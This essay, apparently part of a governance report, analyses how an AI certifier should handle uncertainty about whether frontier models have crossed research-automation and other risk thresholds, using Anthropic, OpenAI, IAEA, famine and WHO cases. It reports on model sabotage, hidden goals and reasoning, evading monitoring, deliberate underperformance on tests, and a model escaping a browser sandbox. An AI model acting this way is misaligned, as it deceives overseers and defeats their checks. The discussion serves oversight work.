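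Developers will also try to stay just below any trigger. The EU's power to designate models that fall below 10²⁵ operations is a sensible answer, because a company that does this still risks a finding against it. But the certifier would have to prove that case itself, so the company would still gain by staying below the trigger.

The cost to smaller firms is the easiest objection to answer. METR's assessment took roughly half a person-year, not counting the time of Anthropic's staff. That would be a serious expense for a start-up of twenty people, though trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. France and Germany argued that a higher EU trigger would ease the burden on local firms. A minimum level of total research spending would exempt most small developers, who are the least likely to speed up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic also recommends sparing them unnecessary work.

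Fairness is harder to establish, because a presumption will impose duties on some developers that have crossed no threshold and done nothing wrong. The notes to Rule 301 describe a 1928 dispute about this problem. Kansas had made bank directors personally liable for deposits they knowingly accepted while their bank was insolvent, and it treated the insolvency as evidence that they knew. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the law because Kansas could have made directors liable in every case, so a milder rule that let them defend themselves was also acceptable. Justice George Sutherland replied in dissent that Kansas had not chosen to do so, and that insolvency alone did not show what a director knew.

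Holmes's argument works well for logging and outside access, which a legislature could reasonably require of every large developer anyway. Sutherland's argument is stronger when the presumption also attaches a label, because investors, customers and other governments may treat "has crossed the threshold" as a finding of fact. A fair law would record a developer subject to the presumption as "presumed to have crossed", and would use "has crossed" only after a certifier had judged the evidence.

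## Whether failing to rule out a crossing should count as a crossing

Spending or the slope of benchmark scores can show when a developer ought to explain itself, but the explanation may not establish whether its models have crossed the threshold. The models may do too well on the developer's tests for anyone to rule out a crossing with confidence, even though nobody can show that one has happened. AI companies have faced this uncertainty several times, mostly over biological weapons and hacking, and have had to act before they knew the answer.

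### Three defaults

A certifier who cannot rule out a crossing can treat the threshold as not crossed, so that the developer carries on as before until somebody proves a crossing. Anthropic's current policy works this way. The certifier can also record a crossing and start every duty attached to it. Under a third option, precautionary treatment, the certifier starts the duties but records only that it could not rule out a crossing.

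Even if the duties are the same, other rules can depend on how the record is worded. For example, Anthropic's current policy requires external review when a crossing is declared, and adopting safeguards as a precaution would not trigger that review. But recording a crossing that nobody has established would mislead outsiders, as would recording a presumption as a finding.

Each default also depends on what "ruled out" means. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote of ruling out a risk "to our satisfaction" but didn't say how low the probability had to be. A certifier can set that limit by comparing the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alarm. If it considers a miss nine times as bad, it can rule out a crossing only when the probability of one is below 10 percent.

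### Biology and hacking came first

Anthropic's 2025 policy was unusually explicit about the undecided case. If the company could not show that a new model was unlikely to reach any threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. To show this, Anthropic had to map the ways the model could cause serious harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out. It also had to forecast whether the results would change before the next round of tests. Anthropic warned in a footnote that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a substantial period, even with models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

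In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger protections it calls ASL-3. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had seen. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the protections, but it switched them on because it could not rule out the need.

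The protections included AI filters that block dangerous biological information in the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic also limited how much data could leave its network, which makes a model harder to steal. Anthropic said it might return to its baseline protections if further study showed that Opus 4 did not need the new ones. It kept the baseline protections for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same generation, because its gains were more modest.

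Anthropic had made most of this decision in advance. Its previous model had improved on some of the weapons-related tests, so the company resolved to apply the safeguards to its next top model even if it had not determined by then that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and to practice running the safeguards.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the company's definition of High. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without comprehensive safeguards. These included training the system to refuse suspicious requests and passing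 some of them to experts for review. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the decision as a model for other developers.

OpenAI's Astra model was a harder case because the possible label was Critical, the company's highest. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule this out. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and began monitoring the model's actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training.

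OpenAI then kept testing Astra, which scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones. Experts also had the model attack a hardened browser, and it broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September OpenAI determined that Astra met the Critical threshold, so the precautions had been in place for 25 days before the company knew they were needed.

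The question about Opus 4 took much longer and was still open nine months later. Holden Karnofsky led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 policy, and his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), says that despite a large randomised trial, the company still had neither compelling evidence that the risk was high nor a good enough case that it was low.

The two cases ended differently largely because of what evaluators can safely test. They can watch a model break into a practice system, where one success is strong evidence of the ability, but they cannot let novices try to build a biological weapon. Research automation is safer to test than biology but slower to test than hacking, since a full trial of replacing researchers would be very expensive and evidence of a speed-up takes months to accumulate. A default for research automation will therefore probably have to last for months,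 and it should impose duties that a developer can bear for that long.

### Opus 4.6 and the old research threshold

Before February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument in which the company identified the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. A model reached AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model.

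Anthropic used one easy checkpoint to rule out both levels. A model that could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours could not have reached either. The checkpoint worked well while models were weak. But in the documentation it published with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had roughly reached the scores below which a crossing could easily be ruled out. The company relied instead on staff impressions and its survey, and determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4.

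The same document gave reasons for doubt. Anthropic thought it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, might be close to the threshold. An experimental scaffold had more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance on one test, and some of the employees surveyed thought the model would already qualify with powerful enough scaffolding. Yet Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, called Opus 4.6 "far from" able to fully automate research in key fields. The two statements are compatible, because running a whole field of research is harder than doing a junior job, but they give very different impressions of how much margin was left.

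When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report, to the standard AI R&D-4 required, for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security, so once Anthropic published the model's sabotage risk report, it had met both AI R&D-4 requirements for a model it had officially found to be below that threshold.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* considers whether Opus 4.6 might, on its own initiative, tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that made a later catastrophe more likely. It argues that Anthropic's training methods were unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, that tests had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It also argues that Opus 4.6 was too limited at long, complex plans and hidden reasoning to do much harm without the company's monitoring detecting it.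 It concludes that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed about the level of risk, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic gave a good reason: it did not want its compliance to depend on difficult and subjective assessments of what models can do. Whether a model will sabotage research is also hard to judge, but unlike the exact duties of a junior researcher, it bears directly on the harm the threshold was meant to prevent.

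The approach had two weaknesses. Anthropic published the report on 10 February, after releasing the model, so a poor result could not have delayed the launch. The report also did not address AI R&D-5. If Anthropic had said it could not rule out AI R&D-4, it would have needed separate evidence that Opus 4.6 could not dramatically speed up research. That evidence would have been worth having anyway, given METR's objection that research can speed up without full automation.

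Version 3.0 replaced the policy two weeks later and dropped the "act as though" rule. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so Opus 4.6 was probably not the cause.

### How much a failure to rule out proves

Failing to rule out a crossing is evidence that the model has crossed, but the strength of that evidence depends on the tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have crossed the threshold, so the prior probability (the chance before any test) is 10 percent. If the tests never clear a model that has crossed, but also fail to clear 20 percent of the 900 that haven't, they leave 280 models in doubt, of which 100 have crossed. The chance that a model in doubt has crossed is then 100/280, or about 36 percent.

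Now suppose the tests are saturated and fail to clear 90 percent of the uncrossed models. They leave 910 models in doubt, of which the same 100 have crossed, and the chance is only about 11 percent. In general,

probability after a failure = *q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *u*]

where *q* is the prior and *u* is the share of uncrossed models that the tests fail to clear.

The last column of the table gives the break-even ratio from the cost formula, above which a certifier should impose the duties.

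| Uncrossed models the tests fail to clear | Chance of a crossing after a failure | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 18% | 4.5 |
| 90% | 11% | 8.1 |
| 100% | 10% | 9 |

A certifier that thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm should impose the duties when good tests fail to rule out a crossing. It should not do so when the tests are saturated, because their failure to rule out a crossing hardly changes the probability that one has occurred. The decision then depends on the certifier's prior assumptions and the default.

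Anthropic's tests seem to have moved down this table. In May 2025 its biology tests could still distinguish Sonnet 4 from Opus 4, so failing to rule out a crossing by Opus 4 was informative. By August 2026 the company's most concrete task-based tests no longer detected improvements in its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Failing to rule out a crossing with tests like these provides very little information about the model.

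Saturation also makes it less reliable when tests clear a model. Suppose the tests wrongly clear 5 percent of models that have crossed, perhaps because the testers used poor tools or the model deliberately underperformed. The chance that a cleared model has in fact crossed is about 0.7 percent with good tests and about 5 percent with saturated ones. The chance is higher with saturated tests because they clear so few of the models that haven't crossed, so wrongly cleared models make up a larger share of those that pass.

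A certifier still has reason for concern once the tests saturate. The progress that saturates a test also makes a crossing more likely, so the prior should rise. With a prior of 30 percent, failing to rule out a crossing on saturated tests raises the probability to 32 percent. Almost all of that 32 percent comes from the prior, which is based on evidence outside the tests, such as the pace of recent progress and how much research the staff have handed over to AI.

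### A rule from nuclear inspections

International law has a rule for a similar problem. States without nuclear weapons sign agreements that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they have not diverted nuclear material to make weapons. Under paragraph 19 of the standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, the agency's board may report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The board does not have to find that the state diverted anything.

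Under the clause, the board "may" act, so a failure to verify has no automatic consequence. The board must also consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

The board made this finding about North Korea on 1 April 1993. Inspectors had found that the country's plutonium did not match its declaration, and North Korea had refused to let them into two sites where they might have found an explanation. The board reported the case to the Security Council without having to prove that a weapons programme existed. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb thirteen years later, so the board was right to act on its doubts, even though its report did not prevent the test.

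The case of Iran is less clear-cut, because the board relied on what Iran had done as well as on what inspectors did not know. On 12 June 2025 it found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement. The resolution based this finding on Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and sites. It treated the agency's inability to give assurance that the programme was entirely peaceful as a further matter that raised questions for the Security Council.

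Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, then stressed that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Within weeks Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, so inspectors knew less than before.

An AI certifier could sensibly borrow the separate finding, "not able to verify", along with the developer's right to respond. But the comparison with states works best for a developer that obstructs the certifier. A state can usually do a lot to resolve doubts by opening its sites and accounting for its material, while an AI developer might share everything and still be unable to rule out a crossing because no adequate test exists. Obstruction is also better evidence of a crossing than a saturated test is, since a developer that has crossed the threshold has more reason to obstruct. A certifier should therefore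 respond more severely when a developer refuses to cooperate than when it honestly doesn't know.

Iran responded by ending its cooperation, even though it had a legal duty to admit inspectors. The risk is greater for voluntary schemes. METR works inside Anthropic only because the company lets it, so a rule that punished Anthropic for an inconclusive assessment could easily end the arrangement.

### Better tests and earlier protection

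Treating an open question as a crossing, as a precaution, gives a developer a reason to build better tests. It gains nothing from them if an open question counts as "not crossed". Suppose the duties triggered by a crossing cost 10 units, and a developer that has not crossed the threshold has a 90 percent chance of bearing them unnecessarily under saturated tests but a 20 percent chance under better ones. Better tests cut its expected cost from 9 units to 2, so it should be willing to pay up to 7 units for them.

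Only developers that believe they are below the threshold have this incentive. A developer that suspects it has crossed would prefer a test that clears every model. Someone independent should therefore check, before the developer runs a test, that the test would be very unlikely to clear a model past the threshold.

Acting on doubt also gives a company an earlier start on safeguards, which take a long time to build. A company that waits for proof before it starts will be unprotected until they are finished. At Anthropic, even moderate protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) needed work from many departments with other priorities. Karnofsky says researchers developed the filters largely because the policy created pressure to do so, and that Anthropic would not otherwise have reached the same level of protection.

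Karnofsky is less sure that the protection was worth the effort. The policy also pushed Anthropic's security staff towards preventing the theft of model weights, possibly at the expense of many smaller improvements. Precautionary duties can therefore take people away from other safety work, even when they succeed.

### Permanent alarm and empty declarations

Precautionary treatment could easily become permanent. A few weeks after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning model as High in biology, again without definitive evidence and in nearly identical words. Once tests can't rule out a crossing for one model, they presumably can't for more capable successors either, so every new model inherits the status unless it expires or somebody finds a better test.

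This may not matter for duties that impose little burden. Filters against biological weapons are worth keeping whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, if they interfere with few legitimate requests. A permanent precaution of this kind is a new minimum standard, and a developer could say so and stop linking it to the threshold. Permanent restrictions on training would be much harder to justify on a probability of 11 percent.

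Karnofsky's more serious objection concerns what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can neither show that risks are low nor convince others that they are high. He expects Anthropic to be in this position for a long time, and he thinks most people would see it as crying wolf if it slowed down alone during that period. When Anthropic announced the new policy in February, it similarly wrote that its own uncertainty gave it only a weak case for action by the whole industry.

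Based on the figures in the table, a certifier using saturated tests would be wrong about eight times in nine if it announced a crossing whenever it failed to rule one out. If it announced only that it could not rule out a crossing, it would always be right, but the statement would apply to nearly every model. People would soon ignore either message.

A more informative notice would give the probability of a crossing and an estimate of how many models below the threshold the tests would have cleared. Readers could then see whether the doubt came from the model or from the tests. OpenAI's August notice about Astra had neither number, but the company gave a definite answer within a month, which probably helped its credibility more than any wording could have. A certifier is unlikely to get a definite answer about research automation that quickly, so it will need the numbers more.

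The grey zone argument is also mainly about persuading other people. A company can keep better logs or secure its own models without first convincing its competitors, and Anthropic took such precautions with Opus 4 while its case to outsiders was weak.

### Reasons not to look

A default with burdensome consequences puts pressure on the people who do the testing. Under the old policy, finding that a model had reached AI R&D-5 would have required security against state-level attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he was glad to remove the pressure.

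This is valuable testimony from someone who was there, though he was also defending a change he had led. It counts against attaching duties that nobody can carry out, whichever default applies. A rule that required proof of a crossing would have created just as much pressure, because the company would then have had a reason to avoid finding the proof.

If failing to rule out a crossing brings duties, a developer that runs no tests takes on those duties too, because it has not ruled anything out. This answers some people's worry that a strict default would discourage testing. Skipping tests would protect a developer only if the default were "not crossed". The 2025 policy reinforced this by requiring new checks whenever six months' worth of improvements in using a model had accumulated, or when a model had made a gain equivalent to four times the computing power.

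Under a strict default, a developer can still lower the standard for ruling a crossing out. Anthropic's switch from benchmarks to softer evidence for Opus 4.6 illustrates the risk, even if the company acted in good faith. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* includes the complaint that evaluations should become more rigorous and more independent as models approach the most consequential thresholds, and that the opposite was happening. It also warns against punishing only the most transparent companies, since others might publish less.

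In its April review, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had emerged since the release. This suggests that a certifier applying the "act as though" rule strictly would have treated Opus 4.6 as past AI R&D-4 in February and might have cleared it by spring. The extra burden on Anthropic would have been small, because it already had the security and was writing the report. Anthropic would mainly have had to finish the report before the release and test separately for AI R&D-5.

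The right default can also differ from one duty to another. Suppose a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as keeping unnecessary logs, but only twice as bad as an unnecessary halt to training. Logs are then justified if the probability of a crossing is above about 5 percent, and a halt only if it is above 33 percent. With a prior of 10 percent, logs are justified even without test results, so they remain justified if saturated tests fail to rule out a crossing. A halt would be justified only if the tests were good enough to clear most models that haven't crossed and still failed to clear this one. Even then, the probability would be 36 percent, only slightly above the 33 percent required.

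## Repeated assessments, graded declarations and withdrawal

Leading developers release several models a year and use others internally, so a certifier has to make the same decisions about logs, security or a halt repeatedly. Evidence builds up between decisions, but each decision is another chance to make a mistake.

### Twelve checks a year

Suppose a certifier checks a developer every month, and each check has a 5 percent chance of indicating a crossing that has not happened. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent.

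Real checks are unlikely to be independent because they usually share benchmarks, a baseline and a scale for task difficulty. An error in one month's result therefore tends to reappear in the next. If all twelve checks had exactly the same error, either all of them would raise a false alarm or none would, and the yearly chance of a false alarm would stay at 5 percent. If they were equivalent to four independent checks, it would be 19 percent. Shared errors make false alarms less likely over the year but harder to recognise, because a flawed benchmark that raises an alarm in March will seem to confirm it in April. A flaw that hides a real crossing will persist in the same way.

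The certifier could keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5 percent over twelve independent checks by lowering the false-positive rate of each check to about 0.43 percent. But stricter checks miss more real crossings. If a real crossing shifts the measurement by 2.5 standard errors, a check with a 5 percent false-positive rate detects it 80 percent of the time, and a check with a 0.43 percent rate detects it only 45 percent of the time.

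It is often better to follow an alarm with a second check that uses different evidence. For example, after a worrying benchmark trend, the developer could run a trial in which some teams work without its newest models. If the second check is independent and has the same error rates, both will give a false alarm in only 0.25 percent of months, and the yearly chance of a false alarm falls to 3 percent. The pair would still detect 64 percent of real crossings. A second study adds cost and delay, so duties that impose little burden should start after the first alarm.

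### Wald's test and the zone between its bounds

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a sequential test for inspecting manufactured goods without testing more of them than necessary. The inspector updates a likelihood ratio after every result. Applied to AI research, this ratio is the probability of the evidence so far if the developer has crossed the threshold, divided by its probability if the developer has not.

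The certifier first chooses the false-positive rate it will tolerate, α, and the false-negative rate, β. It then keeps gathering evidence until the ratio passes one of two bounds:

declare a crossing if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α

rule out a crossing if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)

With α = 10 percent and β = 2 percent, the upper bound is 0.98/0.10 = 9.8 and the lower bound is 0.02/0.90, or about 0.022. The evidence must be 9.8 times as likely under a crossing before the certifier declares one, but 45 times as likely under no crossing before it rules one out. Ruling out takes more evidence because this certifier tolerates fewer misses than false alarms. If every result is three times as likely under a crossing, the likelihood ratio goes from 3 to 9 to 27 and passes the upper bound at the third result. If every result is instead three times as likely under no crossing, the ratio passes the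 lower bound at the fourth.

The two error rates apply approximately to the whole series of results. A certifier can therefore check the ratio after every result without the false-positive rate rising towards 46 percent, as long as each result is new evidence.

Between the bounds, Wald's rule is only to keep testing. A factory can hold back a crate of goods while it tests, but an AI developer goes on training models, so the certifier needs a default for results in this range. METR's assessment of Anthropic would fall well within it. Suppose the certifier compares an acceleration factor of 2.5 (crossed) with one of 1.5 (not crossed). With the margin of error used earlier, a measured factor of 1.9 gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, which is barely evidence either way.

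Weak tests can keep a developer in the zone for a long time. If a good test fails to clear 20 percent of uncrossed models and all crossed ones, each failure to clear a model multiplies the ratio by 5, and two independent failures pass the upper bound. If a saturated test fails to clear 90 percent of uncrossed models and all crossed ones, each failure multiplies the ratio by only 1.11. The certifier would then need 22 independent failures to pass the bound, which would take nearly two years of monthly checks.

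Whether a developer has crossed the threshold may change over two years. Wald's test assumes that the developer either has or has not crossed throughout, so old reassuring results count against new alarming ones. Suppose three results each favour no crossing by 3 to 1, and the next three each favour a crossing by 3 to 1. The combined likelihood ratio is then 1, the same as with no evidence.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method for detecting such changes. In a version that uses likelihood ratios, the certifier resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so the same six results bring it to 27. The method suits a threshold that a developer may cross at any time, but a certifier that uses it for long enough will eventually get a false alarm, so it has to choose a bound that makes false alarms acceptably rare.

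Wald's bounds also do not depend on the initial probability of a crossing. Reaching the upper bound raises an initial probability of 10 percent to 52 percent, and one of 37 percent to 85 percent. A certifier that has set its required confidence according to how harmful each type of error would be should therefore convert the likelihood ratio into a probability before it acts.

### A bar for each duty

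The same probability can justify some duties and not others, because an unnecessary report does much less harm than an unnecessary halt. The table uses a 5 percent bar for reporting to the government and a 75 percent bar for halting training, with two invented bars in between. The three probabilities come from the earlier illustration based on METR's data.

| Duty | Bar | At 0.18 | At 0.37 | At 0.63 |
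|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the government | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep full logs | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add costly security | 40% | No | No | Yes |
| Halt training | 75% | No | No | No |

The dispute over the baseline affects only one of the four duties. If all four had a single bar of 40 percent, the dispute would decide whether the developer had to do all of them or none.

A similar argument applies to the threshold itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government could safely run a single national project to build AI that matches people at every kind of thinking. Under its proposal, technical teams would have to report a capability well before the risk became unacceptable, with a "significant buffer" between the level that requires a report and the level that requires a pause. They would report at regular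 intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever effective computing power had grown by a set amount or a model showed a capability on a predefined list.

Hastings-Woodhouse gives good reasons for the buffer. A model can be dangerous while it is still in training or used only inside the project, and new capabilities can surprise even its developers. If a report arrives when the risk is already unacceptable, the government has no time to prepare.

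The buffer should depend on how much time the government needs to prepare. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months and the government needs eight months, developers should report at a quarter of the level that would justify a pause. Allowing for measurement error would lower the reporting level further.

One objection is that officials would receive too many reports. At a 5 percent bar, as many as 19 in 20 could concern developers that have not crossed the threshold. This is tolerable if each report gives a probability and the reasons for it, and if someone in government has the time and expertise to read it.

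### How famine monitors grade thin evidence

Famine monitors have had to design labels for this kind of uncertainty. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is an international partnership that assesses hunger on a five-phase scale. The IPC (2024) places an area in famine when three conditions hold:

- at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished;
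- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

"Famine with solid evidence" requires clear and compelling evidence on all three thresholds. "Famine with reasonable evidence" requires clear evidence that the area has reached two of them, and a reasonable judgement by analysts that it has probably reached the third. An IPC presentation describes the two classifications as equally severe, differing only in confidence. The IPC also issues "risk of famine" warnings, which describe a worst case that has a realistic chance of happening and do not classify an area. Analysts only classify areas, and governments or international agencies usually make the formal declaration.

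The lower grade, "reasonable evidence", made a difference in Gaza in 2025. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025), published on 22 August, found famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, one of the territory's five districts. Analysts put 30 percent of households there in the worst category for food. Nobody had been able to survey malnutrition in the population, so the committee used arm measurements from children's screening programmes, which have a lower threshold of 15 percent, along with other evidence on food, disease and health care.

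There was much less evidence on deaths. No adequate survey covered the previous six weeks, and the health ministry was attributing about six deaths a day to malnutrition across the whole territory. In a district of 500,000 people, the famine threshold would be 100 deaths a day. But the ministry's count missed people who died at home and those whose injuries became fatal because they were malnourished, and child malnutrition was doubling about every four weeks. The committee reasonably inferred from this that the district had passed the threshold, but its finding depended heavily on that inference.

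An AI certifier could apply a similar rule to three points: that progress has doubled, that the faster pace has lasted, and that automation is a substantial cause. It could require clear evidence on two of them and accept a judgement that the third is likely. If the two clear points are each 95 percent certain, the third is 70 percent likely and all three are independent, the chance that all three hold is 63 percent. If each were 95 percent certain, the chance would be 86 percent. Under the standards of proof in the table, reasonable evidence would justify costly security, while a halt would need solid evidence.

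The committee's report shows a gap in the rule. The committee thought conditions in North Gaza were similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse, but it recommended no classification because it knew too little about the people there. It asked for urgent steps to allow a full assessment. An AI certifier that merely left such cases blank would reward the developers that shared the least. The certifier should instead record that the evidence is insufficient and require the developer to give evaluators access.

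Opponents of a finding can also use the lower grade against it. *Global Hunger Monitor Confirms No Famine in Gaza* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, correctly pointed out that the August finding cited "reasonable evidence" but not "solid evidence". An honest lower grade will always allow this criticism, but hiding the weakness in the evidence would probably do more damage once somebody found it.

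### When to lift a declaration

On 19 December 2025, four months after the famine finding, FAO, UNICEF, WFP and WHO (2025) announced that no part of Gaza was still in famine. They credited the October ceasefire and better access for aid and commercial goods, and called the progress extremely fragile. The phrase "Confirms no famine" in FDD's title could easily suggest that there had never been one, while Arab News' title, *UN declares famine over in Gaza, says ‘situation remains critical’*, makes clear that there had. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) restated on the same day that famine conditions had existed from July to mid-August.

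A certifier that lifts a declaration should therefore say whether the situation has changed or the original finding was wrong. For AI research, which of these applies will depend partly on the kind of threshold. An acceleration factor can fall back below 2 when easy improvements run out. A model that could replace a research staff last year can presumably still replace one, so withdrawing that finding would usually mean correcting a mistake.

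The cost formula supports requiring stronger proof to leave a declared state than to enter it when the duties are expensive to set up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that setting up the duties costs the developer 2 unrecoverable units, running them unnecessarily until the next review costs 1, and missing a crossing over the same period costs 3. Before a declaration, a false alarm costs 2 plus 1, the same as a miss, so the bar for entering is 50 percent.

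After the declaration, the developer has already spent the 2 units on set-up. Continuing the duties unnecessarily costs only 1 more unit, while lifting them by mistake costs 3, so the certifier should lift them only if the probability of a crossing falls below 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. If a mistaken withdrawal would also mean paying the set-up cost again, it costs 5 units and the cutoff falls to 1/6, or about 17 percent. The certifier could then declare a crossing it considered only slightly more likely than not, but would have to be about 83 percent sure there was no crossing before it lifted the duties.

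This argument is weaker for a halt to training. If the developer can pause and resume a training run with little loss, nearly all the loss comes from the length of the halt, and the bar should be about the same for starting and ending it. A small gap is still useful because estimates fluctuate. With a single bar of 75 percent and monthly estimates of 74, 76, 73 and 77 percent, the halt would start in the second month, end in the third and start again in the fourth.

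An expiry date is another way to keep a declaration from outlasting its evidence, but it can leave a gap if the next assessment is late, as happened in Sudan. In September 2025 analysts classified two towns there, El Fasher and Kadugli, as in famine and projected that this would last through January 2026. No new analysis was ready when that period ended. In February the IPC (2026) issued an alert that classified no areas but called for a new analysis "without delay". The results came out in May, and WFP, FAO and UNICEF's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) reported that no area was currently in famine. An AI rule would need to specify what applies during such a gap. Heavy duties could lapse on the expiry date while logs and reporting continued until the next assessment.

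According to the IPC (2026), conditions in the two towns had improved by May largely because the people affected by famine had moved elsewhere. The situation in some isolated areas remained dire and was probably underreported, and 14 areas were still at risk. The IRC's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* reports that by October, child malnutrition in two camps in South Darfur had passed the famine threshold. A developer's measured pace could likewise fall because the developer had moved its most automated research to a subsidiary or partner that the certifier did not examine. The certifier should check whether work has moved in this way before lifting a declaration.

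Withdrawal is easier when the original warning names the event it depends on. In September, IPC's *Somalia* (2026) tied a new risk of famine to flooding from El Niño. By late November the extreme flooding had not happened and looked unlikely before the end of the year, so analysts lifted the warning for displaced people in the city of Baidoa, according to Williams's *Baidoa famine risk eases* (2026). The area remained in the emergency phase, one step below famine. An AI certifier could similarly announce that it would lift a declaration if, for example, two assessments in a row put the acceleration factor below 1.5.

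Evaluators have to re-examine a declaration often enough to keep the evidence current, but not so often that they can't do it properly. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If declarations expired every three months, a similar team would be busy with one developer almost all year, so a full review every six months is more realistic. Quarterly reports and major new models could trigger an earlier one.

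### False alarms and late warnings

The World Health Organization (WHO) has been accused of warning both too eagerly and too late. It declared swine flu a pandemic in June 2009, and when the disease proved milder than many had feared, a Council of Europe inquiry accused it of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. WHO did not declare an international emergency over Ebola in West Africa until August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. Nearly 1,000 people had died by then, and the final toll was over 11,000. How much the criticism over swine flu contributed to the delay is unclear, because officials also worried that a declaration would harm the affected countries.

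The current Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tests WHO's newer, graded system. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) reports that the organisation reviewed the epidemic in August and kept its declaration of an international emergency, but did not raise it to the higher grade, a "pandemic emergency". Health workers had reported about 5,000 cases, and modelling suggested the true number of infections could be three to four times as high. The committee warned that the epidemic could exceed the West African one.

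Under the rules for these emergencies, WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless it renews them. WHO (2026) updated its recommendations in November after another committee meeting, so the response did not end on the expiry date while the epidemic continued.

The committee also named the loss of trust in authorities and responders as a major obstacle, along with insecurity and poor coordination. This shows that a response depends on trust, but it is weak evidence of alarm fatigue because the committee did not blame the loss of trust on earlier false alarms. Its main complaint was that basic measures such as tracing contacts and isolating patients had not reached enough people, and a declaration does little good without such measures.

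Famine monitoring offers better evidence of fading attention, although the warnings there were not false. The IPC Famine Review Committee had examined the crisis in Gaza four times before August 2025 without finding famine. Its August report described a cycle in which an alert led to more supplies, conditions improved slightly, and restrictions returned after a few months as international attention moved elsewhere. A system of graded warnings can therefore fail if each warning prompts only enough action to end that warning.

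Waiting for the highest grade also has a clear drawback. The IPC acknowledges that many people will already have died by the time anyone declares a famine. Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives* quotes one view that the classification does not come too late, but donors need to step in earlier. That is an argument for attaching real duties to the lower grades, and it applies equally well to AI, where safeguards take a long time to build.

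Alarm fatigue could still become a serious problem if a certifier made every alarm public. Suppose it checks ten developers every month with a 5 percent false-positive rate, and two of them cross the threshold during the year. The other eight would produce about five false alarms, so most alarms would be false even if the certifier caught both crossings. The certifier would do better to send early alarms confidentially to the officials who must act on them, and to announce a crossing publicly only after a second check on different evidence. Because outsiders cannot check confidential alarms, the certifier should publish how many it sent and what became of them.

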